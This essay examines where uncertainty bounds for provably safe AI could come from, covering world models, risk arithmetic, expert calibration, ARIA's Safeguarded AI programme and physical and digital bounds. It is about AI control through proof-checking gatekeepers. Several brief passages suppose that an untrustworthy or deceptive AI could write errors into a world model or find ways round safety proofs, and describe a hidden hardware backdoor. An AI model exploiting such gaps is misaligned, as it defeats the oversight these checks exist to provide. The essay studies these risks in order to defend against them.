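# Where the uncertainty bounds in provably safe AI would come from

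## What a safety guarantee relative to a model says, and what it leaves out

Guaranteed safe AI, also called provably safe AI, is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee against causing harm. Developers now judge an AI system's safety mainly by testing it. People or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, and the developer fixes what they find. If a test finds nothing, the developer still doesn't know how much it missed. The proposals instead draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where builders must justify their estimate of the chance of an accident before a machine goes into service.

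Any such guarantee is relative to a mathematical model. A proof can show that a system is safe if the world behaves as the model describes, but it does not show that the world does behave that way. The proposals therefore need an uncertainty bound, a stated limit on how far reality may differ from the model. Now that AI does much of the work of writing proofs, the value of a guarantee increasingly depends on that bound and on the reasons for believing it.

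### Three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account, in which a guarantee has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, often with a permitted probability of harm. The verifier proves or checks that the system meets the specification within the world model.

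One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. For each sequence, the system has to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Without a world model, a verifier could check only relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that the system rejects every sequence on a given list. Whether an unlisted sequence would make people ill depends on biology, so verifying that requires a mathematical model of the biology.

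In the formal version of the definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set means the modeller does not have to commit to exact odds, as a single distribution would require. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and legibly. The modeller lists a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against every behaviour in the class.

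The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overapproximate them. A sound overapproximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A proof that holds for every behaviour the model allows therefore holds for the real ones too, so the modeller can get details wrong as long as the model still includes every real behaviour. However, the extra behaviours may include harmful ones that never occur in reality but still block the proof. TheQualifier "if feasible" is also a large concession, because where overapproximation is not feasible, the guarantee rests on a model that may leave out some real behaviour.

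### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way the developers built the system.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which spell out causes and their probabilities. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have written, such as those in the scientific literature.
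- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full. Machine learning may have helped to produce them.
- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, use no world model. At level 0, nobody has written the assumptions down. A level 5 guarantee makes no assumptions about the world, so it would need no uncertainty bound, but there are few harms people care about that a system could avoid in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with, for example, rigorous models of a machine's own sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

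Progress up the scale has been slow. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes safety guaranteed by design among its research directions, but says that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which learned world models came with a measurable abstraction error, which is at least the right kind of quantity for an uncertainty bound.

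Predictive accuracy does not provide the bound that a safety guarantee needs. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from accuracy, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Accuracy is also usually an average rather than a limit on error, so a model that is right at almost every step can still be wrong at the one where a mistake is dangerous.

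### A running example

A very small system is enough to show how the parts fit together. Let x be the amount by which the temperature of a storage tank departs from its target, in units chosen so that the tank is safe while |x| ≤ 1. At each step a controller halves the departure, and something from outside adds to it or takes away from it:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0.

The term w is a disturbance, an outside influence that the model bounds but does not predict. Suppose the engineer assumes |w| ≤ 0.4. In the worst case, the disturbance always pushes in the same direction at full strength, which takes x through 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 towards 0.8. If |x| is at most 0.8 now, then at the next step it is at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it never exceeds 0.8 and the tank stays safe with a margin.

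Now suppose that the disturbance can in fact reach 0.6. The same worst case takes x through 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.05, which exceeds the limit at the third step, and then on toward 1.2. The proof is still correct, because it established only that |x| never exceeds 0.8 *if* |w| never exceeds 0.4, and that condition does not hold here.

The engineer could have assumed any bound on w up to 0.5 and still proved that |x| stays within 1. A bound of 10 would be much easier to believe, but it is vacuous, meaning that it is so wide that it is true but permits no useful conclusion. The engineer therefore knew before looking at the tank that a useful bound had to be 0.5 or lower, and could easily be tempted to settle on 0.4 because the proof goes through. The proof's success is not evidence that w stays within 0.4, so the engineer needs some other reason to believe it.

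### The gap between model and world

On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that there is no reason to think a proof that the warning system's program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with a specification, but both use the terms of the designers' model, which in this case had not allowed for the moon.

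Smith argued that program verification deals with the relation between a program and a model, and that nobody had a theory of the relation between a model and the world. A simulation does not test the model against the world, because it runs on the model too.

Forty years later, the gap appears in formal work as a list of assumptions. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system in which an AI agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each action, such as a payment or a booking, before the action can run. They prove that the agent's actions keep the system's records within an agreed contract, however malicious the agent is. To extend this guarantee from the records to the world, they need two further assumptions: fidelity, that the records remain a valid description of the world, and adequacy, that any world that fits a compliant record is safe.

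Their travel example shows how fidelity could fail. A contract caps a family's spending at 2,000 euros including fees, and every booking carries a proof that the recorded total stays under the cap. If a hotel then charges a fee that the ledger doesn't record, the family has overspent even though every proof still checks. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to review the evidence for fidelity before they sign, and to record who is responsible for any remaining assumptions. This is sensible contract practice, but it assigns blame for a false assumption without making the assumption more likely to be true.

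Safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a system is safe, have the same gap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls it contextual doubt, meaning doubt about the operating conditions that the whole argument assumes.

### What the proof supplies and what it does not

The position is easier to see with two numbers. Let δ be the limit that the proof establishes: if the world lies within the model's bounds, the probability of harm is at most δ. Let ε be a limit on the probability that the bounds fail. Where they hold, the proof caps the risk. Where they fail, the proof implies nothing, and the only safe assumption is that harm is certain. Putting the cases together,

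P(harm) ≤ δ(1 − ε) + ε ≤ δ + ε.

The proof supplies δ. Something else has to supply ε.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived the same formula for safety-critical software. They imagined an expert who will say only that a system's probability of failure is below y, with doubt x that this is so. The worst set of beliefs compatible with that statement puts all the confidence at exactly y and all the doubt at certain failure. The probability that the system fails on a given demand is then x + y − xy. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, this gives a failure probability of about 1.1%, which is eleven times the claimed limit and comes mostly from the expert's 1% doubt.

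Making δ very small therefore does little to reduce δ + ε when ε is moderate. If δ is one in a billion and ε is one in a thousand, the sum is about one in a thousand, and a proof that cut δ to one in a trillion would barely change it.

δ + ε may overstate the risk, because a failed bound need not end in harm. In the running example, a single disturbance of 0.6 that strikes while |x| is within 0.8 cannot take |x| beyond 1.0, so the tank stays safe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) allows for this possibility. It considers a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and supposes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is unsound and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure and a thousandth of the worst case. But this lower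 total depends on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, which the paper regards as the hardest of the quantities to estimate. Including that probability in a guarantee means relying on a second, unproven model of how the world behaves when the first argument fails.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can be unsound: its background theory may be inadequate, its model may be inadequate, or its calculations may contain a mistake. Machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation mistakes, which is a considerable gain. They thought it not unreasonable to assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, had about thirty steps. Even with a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step, the chance of at least one flaw would be 0.3%. The argument's conclusion was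 that the risk was below two in a billion per year.

A proof checker would have caught algebra mistakes in those thirty steps, but not the flaw later found in the case for the collider's safety. That case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. If it had not survived, nobody would be here to notice, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody corrected the model until the collider had been running for five years.

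In older industries, ε has tended to come from human judgement. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The plan required protection software that would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the rest of the plant showed that a limit of one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that. Nobody could state how confident they were in either figure. Bishop and colleagues observe that doubt about assumptions is harder to quantify than doubt from a shortage of test data, and is likely to require expert judgement.

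### Error that accumulates over time

Dalrymple and colleagues address world-model error in a footnote. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a system provably meets its specification relative to the model over n steps, then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the formula gives 0.999 over 1,000 steps and 0.37 over a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the figure at 0.999 for that long, ε would have to be near one in a billion.

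The 0.37 is a lower bound on the probability of safety, not a forecast, since the model can be wrong at some step without anyone being harmed. Errors also need not be independent across steps. If the model is either always right or wrong from the start, running the system for longer adds no new risk of error. The formula does, however, require ε to bound the chance of an error at each step *given that none has occurred before*. If ε bounds only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the general lower bound is 1 − nε, which is zero after a million steps and therefore vacuous. The footnote is meant as a very simple example, and its arithmetic is correct, but it assumes there is "reason to believe" that ε is small, and that reason is disputed.

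Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model well. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, and testing relies on such beliefs too. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence about the next million only if other drivers behave as before, and they may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Still, a numerical guarantee implies more than that its assumptions are explicit, and an assumption can be explicit without anyone knowing how likely it is to be true.

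### Kinds of uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" covers several different ways the engineer's model of the tank could be wrong, and the engineer can account for only some of them in the model.

The disturbance might be random with a known distribution. Suppose w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then w has no hard limit, but the risk is easy to compute. In the long run, the chance that |x| is above 1 at any given step is about 15 in a million. This kind of uncertainty belongs in δ. Bishop and colleagues call it aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty in people's beliefs about the world.

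Or the engineer may have the right equation but the wrong numbers in it. If the controller leaves 0.6 of the departure at each step instead of 0.5, a disturbance of 0.4 can push x towards 1.0, leaving no margin. If it leaves 0.7, x can approach 1.33. This uncertainty about parameters is epistemic, and measurement can reduce it. Until then, the engineer can put a probability distribution over the unknown factor or require a proof that holds for every plausible value.

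Sometimes there is no good basis for any particular probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty, and it is usually represented as a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. The assumption |w| ≤ 0.4 was already of this kind, because the proof covered every sequence of disturbances within the limit, including any an adversary might choose. Dalrymple and colleagues consider handling Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty together a key challenge for world models, and the sets of distributions in their formal definition allow for both.

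Misspecification means that the truth lies outside every model under consideration. For example, the tank's contents might start to react above a certain temperature and produce heat of their own. An engineer can always include such an effect in w by making the bound on w wide enough, but an engineer who has not thought of the effect won't know how wide that is. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the role of lithium-7. Widening the uncertainty on the parameters they had considered would not have made up for the missing reaction.

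A world model can include randomness, unknown parameters and Knightian uncertainty, which raise δ or enlarge the set that the proof must cover. Misspecification is outside the model by definition, and ε is its probability. Widening the model can reduce ε, though not to zero, but then less can be proved. As Ord and colleagues point out, no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would require a further argument about it.

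There are five main views on where the bounds would come from. Experts could write them, as in a programme of the British research agency ARIA. They could follow from physical law and engineering design, or from Bayesian probabilities over many candidate models. Engineers could also estimate them from measured data. The fifth view is that no source can provide useful bounds for open environments. Four questions test these views: whether anyone can validate a very small bound, what happens when a bound is wrong, whether it still holds when an AI searches for plans, and whether anyone can keep it up to date while the system runs.

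## Bounds written by experts

The most direct way to get an uncertainty bound is to ask people who know the system. Scientists and engineers would write the world model and its bounds with drafting help from AI systems, then audit the result before anyone relies on a proof about it. For the storage tank, an engineer who had run such tanks for years would decide whether |w| ≤ 0.4 is a safe assumption.

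### Sound without being exact

A world model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee, which makes the experts' task easier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees. This is true whether the temperature is 12 degrees or 49, so the modeller doesn't need to know the exact value. A safety guarantee needs a model that is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. The model doesn't have to be complete, which would mean implying everything that is true.

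Experts who are unsure about something can therefore use sound overapproximation deliberately, making the model allow more behaviours. They also have less to measure. The proof about the tank started from x = 0, but any starting point with |x| ≤ 0.8 would have given the same limit, so the engineer needs only a rough idea of the initial temperature.

The essay applies the idea to biology. Nobody could predict exactly how ill a virus would make a particular person, but the essay proposes a way to show that a virus cannot infect people at all. The check would simulate a tiny patch of cell membrane to test every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. The virus passes if no pair could get it into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies because it overapproximates.

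The check still depends on expert judgement. It is sound only if viruses have no other way to infect people and the simulation never misses a pair that would let a virus into a cell, and biologists would have to vouch for both. The check also covers only part of what DNA screening needs, because a toxin can harm someone without any virus entering a cell.

Cautious bounds have drawbacks in engineering too. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes how electricity grid operators keep backup plants running at part capacity in case supply or demand suddenly changes. These plants often burn coal or gas while renewable power goes to waste. The size of this reserve is in effect an expert bound on how much supply or demand could suddenly change. Operators set it generously because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion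 a year on balancing supply and demand. Part of the case for an AI controller is that it could run the grid with smaller margins, but it would need a tighter bound than the one operators now trust.

A model can also be useful without any bound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the developers represented it with three extra springs and fitted the simulation to data. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating every beginner but none of the advanced players. The essay cites this as evidence that a good abstraction can leave out most of the physics, but concedes that the abstraction has no certified error bound and suggests that a runtime monitor could catch deviations. That may be enough for a game, but a proof about the robot's safety would need a bound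 on the error in the spring approximation.

### Sets of probabilities

Experts often know too little to name one probability but enough to name a range. Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that works with such ranges. It replaces a single distribution with a set C of distributions, so that the probability of harm becomes an interval running from the lowest value in the set to the highest. To guarantee a limit δ, a verifier has to check the highest:

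max P(harm) ≤ δ, over all P in C.

Suppose that experts put the chance of harm at each step of some process between 0.001 and 0.01, whatever has happened before. The verifier can work backwards from the end. Let r(n) be the worst-case chance of harm when n steps remain, so that r(1) = 0.01. With more steps left, harm either happens now, with probability p, or may still happen later:

r(n) = max [p + (1 − p) r(n − 1)], with p between 0.001 and 0.01.

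The result always increases with p, so the verifier uses p = 0.01 at every step. This gives r(2) = 0.0199, and after 100 steps the worst case is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If p is 0.001 at every step, the chance after 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

The experts' range therefore implies a chance of harm between 9.5% and 63%, and only the 63% can go into a guarantee. If the specification permits 10%, the verifier must reject the system, even though the true chance may be lower. For the system to pass, the experts would have to lower the top of their range from 0.01 to about 0.00105, which would leave almost no range.

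Putting a probability distribution over the range would give a lower chance of harm than assuming the worst case, but the result depends on the distribution. If p is the same at every step and every value from 0.001 to 0.01 is equally likely, the chance of harm over 100 steps is about 40%. If every value of its logarithm is equally likely instead, the chance is about 30%. Someone who knows only the range has no reason to prefer either figure. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, argues more generally that some sets of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so a modelling language must be able to leave possibilities open without weighting them.

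The sets are usually convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. A mixture never gives a worse result than the worse of the two distributions, so if the set has finitely many corners, the verifier only needs to check those. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, describes an agent whose beliefs are convex sets of distributions and which picks the action with the best worst-case result. Dalrymple noticed that researchers studying computer programs had independently arrived at much the same structure, and asked whether the two could be unified.

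This mathematics accurately carries the experts' range into the guarantee, but it doesn't help decide whether 0.01 was high enough.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple wrote the 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within agreed limits and only with a proof. The world model would be the "root of trust" for these proofs, so teams of humans had to audit it and be able to read the modelling language. AI assistants would draft the models under expert supervision, extracting equations from scientific papers and physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings. Other AI systems would search for the worst case among the possibilities the model left open.

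Dalrymple also set criteria for a first application. Scientists should already broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it, and small differences in its starting state should not greatly change the outcome. Ideally, the system would be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly describes electrical grids and supply chains as suitable, and chatbots as unsuitable because natural language is too open. Problems that depend on what individual people do are also poor candidates, unless individual differences average out across a crowd. Defenders of expert bounds therefore limit their strongest case to certain kinds of systems.

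In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning award, for which it had been about to choose a team, and put the money into a broader set of tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure connections that run over the internet.

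ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems. One reason, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, is that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Demonstrating a safer way to deploy such AI would have less effect if anyone could get the AI and deploy it without that method. Cybersecurity was the more urgent need, and ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

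Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan starts with cybersecurity, and Ammann hopes to move on to systems such as energy networks and medical devices as the tools mature. Experts are still central to the plan. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann writes, trust comes to depend on the specifications and "surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully. The programme is therefore developing tools to show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and unstated assumptions.

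ARIA did not say it made the change because experts had failed to write good bounds. Still, starting with software postpones the hardest test of expert bounds, which is bounding things that nobody designed, such as demand for electricity. A firewall is easier because its designers decide how its code behaves.

For scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann considers a weaker goal, "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". These fields have mixed evidence and uncertain causes, so proving a model correct may not be possible. A consistency check could still catch an epidemic model in which the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people don't add up to the population. But the numbers can add up in a model whose infection rate is wrong by a factor of three, so consistency gives no limit on ε, the probability that the model's bounds fail.

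### What the funded projects used

Before it changed course, ARIA funded a first round of projects on physical and commercial systems. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for this round and planned £8.4 million for a second, which it later dropped. The first-round projects are the most natural place to look for expert bounds in use.

One of them, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate the electric cars, heat pumps and batteries connected to Britain's grid. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains a separate neural network for each device. Once deployed, each neural network acts only on local observations, without communicating with the others. Training uses a model of how alternating current flows through a three-phase distribution network to teach the devices to respect that network's limits. The model's equations come from electrical physics, which is a better source than opinion, but the real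 distribution network may differ from the model, for instance because somebody has installed solar panels that the model doesn't include. Training against the model doesn't limit that difference. The project's page, *ARIA SAGEflex* (PSAL Oxford), lists test problems, a software platform and requirements for the gatekeeper among the project's aims, but gives no numerical bound on model error.

The supply-chain project is the clearest case of expert knowledge going into a model. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Interviews are a sensible way to learn which steps exist and what tends to go wrong, but they seem less suited to finding the longest possible delay, since each person has seen only the delays that happened during their own career.

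The public descriptions of other projects are about their aims. Lindus Health (2025) announced a collaboration with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford on safe and reliable AI for designing clinical trials. Yoshida and Dave Parker also lead a project on AI in business processes, which, according to the University of Oxford (2025), will use probabilistic models to provide quantitative guarantees. Someone has to supply the probability of each event in such a model before a verifier can calculate anything. Dalrymple also mentions a project at AstraZeneca to simulate the manufacture of medicines.

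None of these descriptions gives a figure for how far reality may depart from the model, or explains how to arrive at one. The 2024 thesis had planned the first phase for gathering requirements and drafting models by hand, so this omission shouldn't count as a failure. But the descriptions also give no example of experts writing a bound for a physical system and then testing it against that system, so evidence of how well experts do this has to come from elsewhere.

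### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

Physicists routinely publish error estimates with their measurements, and decades later those estimates can be checked. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined, among other cases, 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958. The 98% intervals implied by the published errors should have missed the true value about 2% of the time, but they missed it 11% of the time. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The speed is about 299,792, so his value was wrong by four times its stated error.

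Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists also tended to understate the errors in their measurements of other constants. Part of the explanation is systematic error, which shifts every reading in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it. To allow for it, a physicist has to judge how large an undiscovered flaw might be. Anyone who sets a bound on a world model has to make the same kind of judgement, usually about something much less well understood than light.

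A guarantee is more exposed to overconfidence than a single measurement, because all its bounds have to hold at once. Suppose a world model has 20 parameters, each with a 98% interval, and misses are independent. If the intervals are as good as the experts say, all 20 contain the true value with probability 67%. If each interval contains the true value 89% of the time, as the intervals for the speed of light did, that probability falls to about 10%, and ε in the earlier formula rises from 0.33 to 0.90. Even 0.33 is too high for a useful guarantee, so experts would need to give intervals at far higher confidence than 98%.

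Experts could widen their intervals to compensate, but they would have to judge how much to widen them, and the proof may not hold with the wider bounds. In the tank example, the engineer can raise the bound on |w| from 0.4 to 0.5, an increase of a quarter, before the proof fails, whereas Birge would have had to multiply the stated error by four.

A better remedy is to find out which experts give good intervals. Roger Cooke developed a method for this at Delft University of Technology. An analyst asks each expert about the quantities of interest and at least ten others from the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median, and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, with about half of those above the median.

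The analyst then scores the expert's statistical accuracy as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow intervals, since otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product of the two scores determines the weight of the expert's other answers, and experts with very poor accuracy usually receive no weight.

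*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that used the method, with 320 experts in total. On questions from their own field, 227 of the experts, or about seven in ten, had an accuracy score below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the claim that an expert is well calibrated. Weighting the experts by score generally worked better than weighting them equally.

These results are evidence against trusting a bound just because an expert wrote it, but they don't rule out trusting bounds from experts who have passed a test. Practice with quick feedback also seems to help. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters get feedback the next day, whereas an engineer who bounds a once-in-a-century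 disturbance may never get any. Cooke's test has a related limit, because a dozen questions can show that an expert's 90% intervals are poor but can't confirm a one-in-a-million bound.

Ammann's plan includes tools for eliciting and auditing assumptions, but it does not mention scoring the people who supply them. Scoring them would take few resources compared with the rest of the programme, and it would give a guarantee's users a better basis for judging those people than their job titles.

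The same problem arises if a language model drafts the world model, because it may well propose the numbers too, and a busy expert may accept them. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Elliot Epstein, John Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several language models for rough numerical estimates with intervals. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Statistical correction afterwards raised coverage to 99% on the same kind of question, and newer models may do better. An auditor could also put Cooke's calibration questions to the AI assistant. This would be easier than testing people because the assistant can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, though some of the answers may have been in its training data.

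### Assumptions on paper

One defense of guaranteed safe AI is that every safety method rests on assumptions, and this one at least states them. That defense applies to expert bounds too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that, short of a full solution to aligning an AI system's goals with human ones, it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones.

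The reply is persuasive as a comparison between methods, because the developers who judge that a system has passed enough tests can be overconfident too. The essay proposes that AI specialised in the modelling language should help human experts, who should be able to audit everything in the finished model. It argues against handing the modelling over to AI entirely, because a mistaken or deceptive system could then write its errors into the world model.

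However, the reply does not show that any particular bound is right. Critics also argue that in open environments, any range wide enough to be safe would be too wide to be informative.

A more practical benefit of writing an assumption down is that other people can try to refute it. If an engineer records that |w| ≤ 0.4, a colleague can search the tank's logs for a larger disturbance, and a single reading of 0.45 would refute the bound. This works well for bounds that fail often enough for someone to notice. A disturbance above 0.4 that occurs once in fifty years would probably not be in the logs, so the engineer would need a reason to rule it out that doesn't rely on past observations.

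## Bounds from physical law and from designed digital systems

Physics can give an engineer a reason to rule out a large disturbance that nobody has observed. Suppose the storage tank holds 1,000 kilograms of water, x is in degrees Celsius and each step lasts five minutes. Warming that much water by one degree takes about 4.19 million joules. If heat can enter or leave at no more than 5 kilowatts, at most 1.5 million joules can do so in one step, so the disturbance can change the temperature by at most 0.36 degrees. Therefore |x| never exceeds 0.72.

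This replaces a question about temperature with an easier one about heat flow. The engineer can settle part of it by design, for instance by connecting the heater to a supply too weak to exceed the limit. A fire next door or an unsuspected reaction in the tank would still break the bound while obeying the laws of physics.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose basing AI safety on both physical law and design. Every dangerous machine, such as a DNA synthesiser, a military drone or a chip that runs AI, would contain secure hardware that checks for compliance with a formal rule before the machine acts. They call this a provable contract. Even an untrustworthy AI could write the machine's software and the proof that the software complies, because people would control the specification and the proof checker. The checker can be short, and they cite one that takes 300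 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that such hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could operate a perpetual motion machine. This is true only if the hardware behaves as its formal model describes. They acknowledge this by listing the problem of bounding the error in models of physical systems among the challenges that researchers still have to solve. They therefore show where to look for ε, the chance that the model's bounds fail, but do not give its value.

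### Approximations with known errors

They suggest starting with the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use. For some of these, anyone can calculate the error. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, for example, approximates Einstein's, and for slow objects its relative error is about ¾(v/c)², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a drone flying at 30 metres per second, the error is less than one part in 100 trillion. An engineer can ignore this error or add it to the bound without needing an expert to guess its size.

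The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has objected that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the objection with approval. The objection seems weak for ordinary machines, because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it, which is why engineers still use Newton's mechanics for drones. It is stronger for a superintelligent AI that might find and exploit effects nobody has tested.

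A more common danger is that engineers apply the right physics to an incomplete description of the system. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have predicted its yield with known physics if they had accounted for the lithium-7 in its fuel. A bound derived from physical law can therefore be wrong if the description leaves out something that affects the result.

### Why a digital model can be nearly exact

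Engineers can shorten that inventory by building the system themselves, because they can restrict the system until it fits their model. A chip designer can do this, but an expert modeling a virus has to widen the model until it includes whatever the virus might do.

The standard example is a chip manufacturer's design rules, which specify how wide each wire must be and how much space to leave between wires. If a layout follows these rules and the manufacturing goes to plan, the circuits should behave as logic gates, and the designer doesn't have to solve the equations of electromagnetism for the whole chip. The rules forbid some layouts that would have worked, but they let the designer use a much simpler model.

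Logic gates also remove small errors. In a common family of older 5-volt chips, a gate that outputs a 0 produces at most 0.4 volts, and the next gate reads anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Noise of up to 0.4 volts on the wire between them therefore has no effect, because the second gate outputs a new, clean signal. Disturbances don't build up in a digital circuit as long as each stays within this margin, whereas they can in the tank because its controller only halves a departure at each step.

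A slightly larger noise margin can make errors in a digital system far rarer, and few natural systems let an engineer reduce uncertainty so much with so small a change. In a chip with a billion gates that each switch a billion times a second, normally distributed noise would exceed a margin of ten standard deviations about once every day and a half. It would exceed a margin of twelve standard deviations about once in 18 million years.

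The calculation covers only the noise it describes. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and an overheated chip can fail in ways the normal distribution doesn't describe. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a worse case, a "demonically clever" attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip. Running a certain rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A model made of logic gates doesn't include the capacitor, so a proof about the gates would still succeed.

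This example also shows a limit of one of Tegmark and Omohundro's main arguments for proof. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some way to violate it must exist, and a powerful enough AI may find it. The argument works inside the formal model, but a proof that the model has no violation doesn't rule out one in the physical chip. They want protected factories, chips that are easy to inspect, and sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. Ideally, they would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which requires a model of every such attack.

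Computers are built in layers, and each needs its own bound. Transistors implement gates, gates implement instructions, and instructions implement programs. If layer i fails to behave as its model describes with probability at most εᵢ, then

P(some layer fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

As with δ + ε, the largest term dominates, so improving the other layers achieves little. The worst layer is often one that people don't think of as part of the computer, such as its configuration.

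### Gatekeepers and lists

Design can also reduce what a model has to cover. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. For an unfamiliar sequence, such a proof would need a model of biology. A simpler gatekeeper would hold a list of approved sequences and make nothing else. Its designers would have to prove only that

if the machine makes sequence s, then s is on the list.

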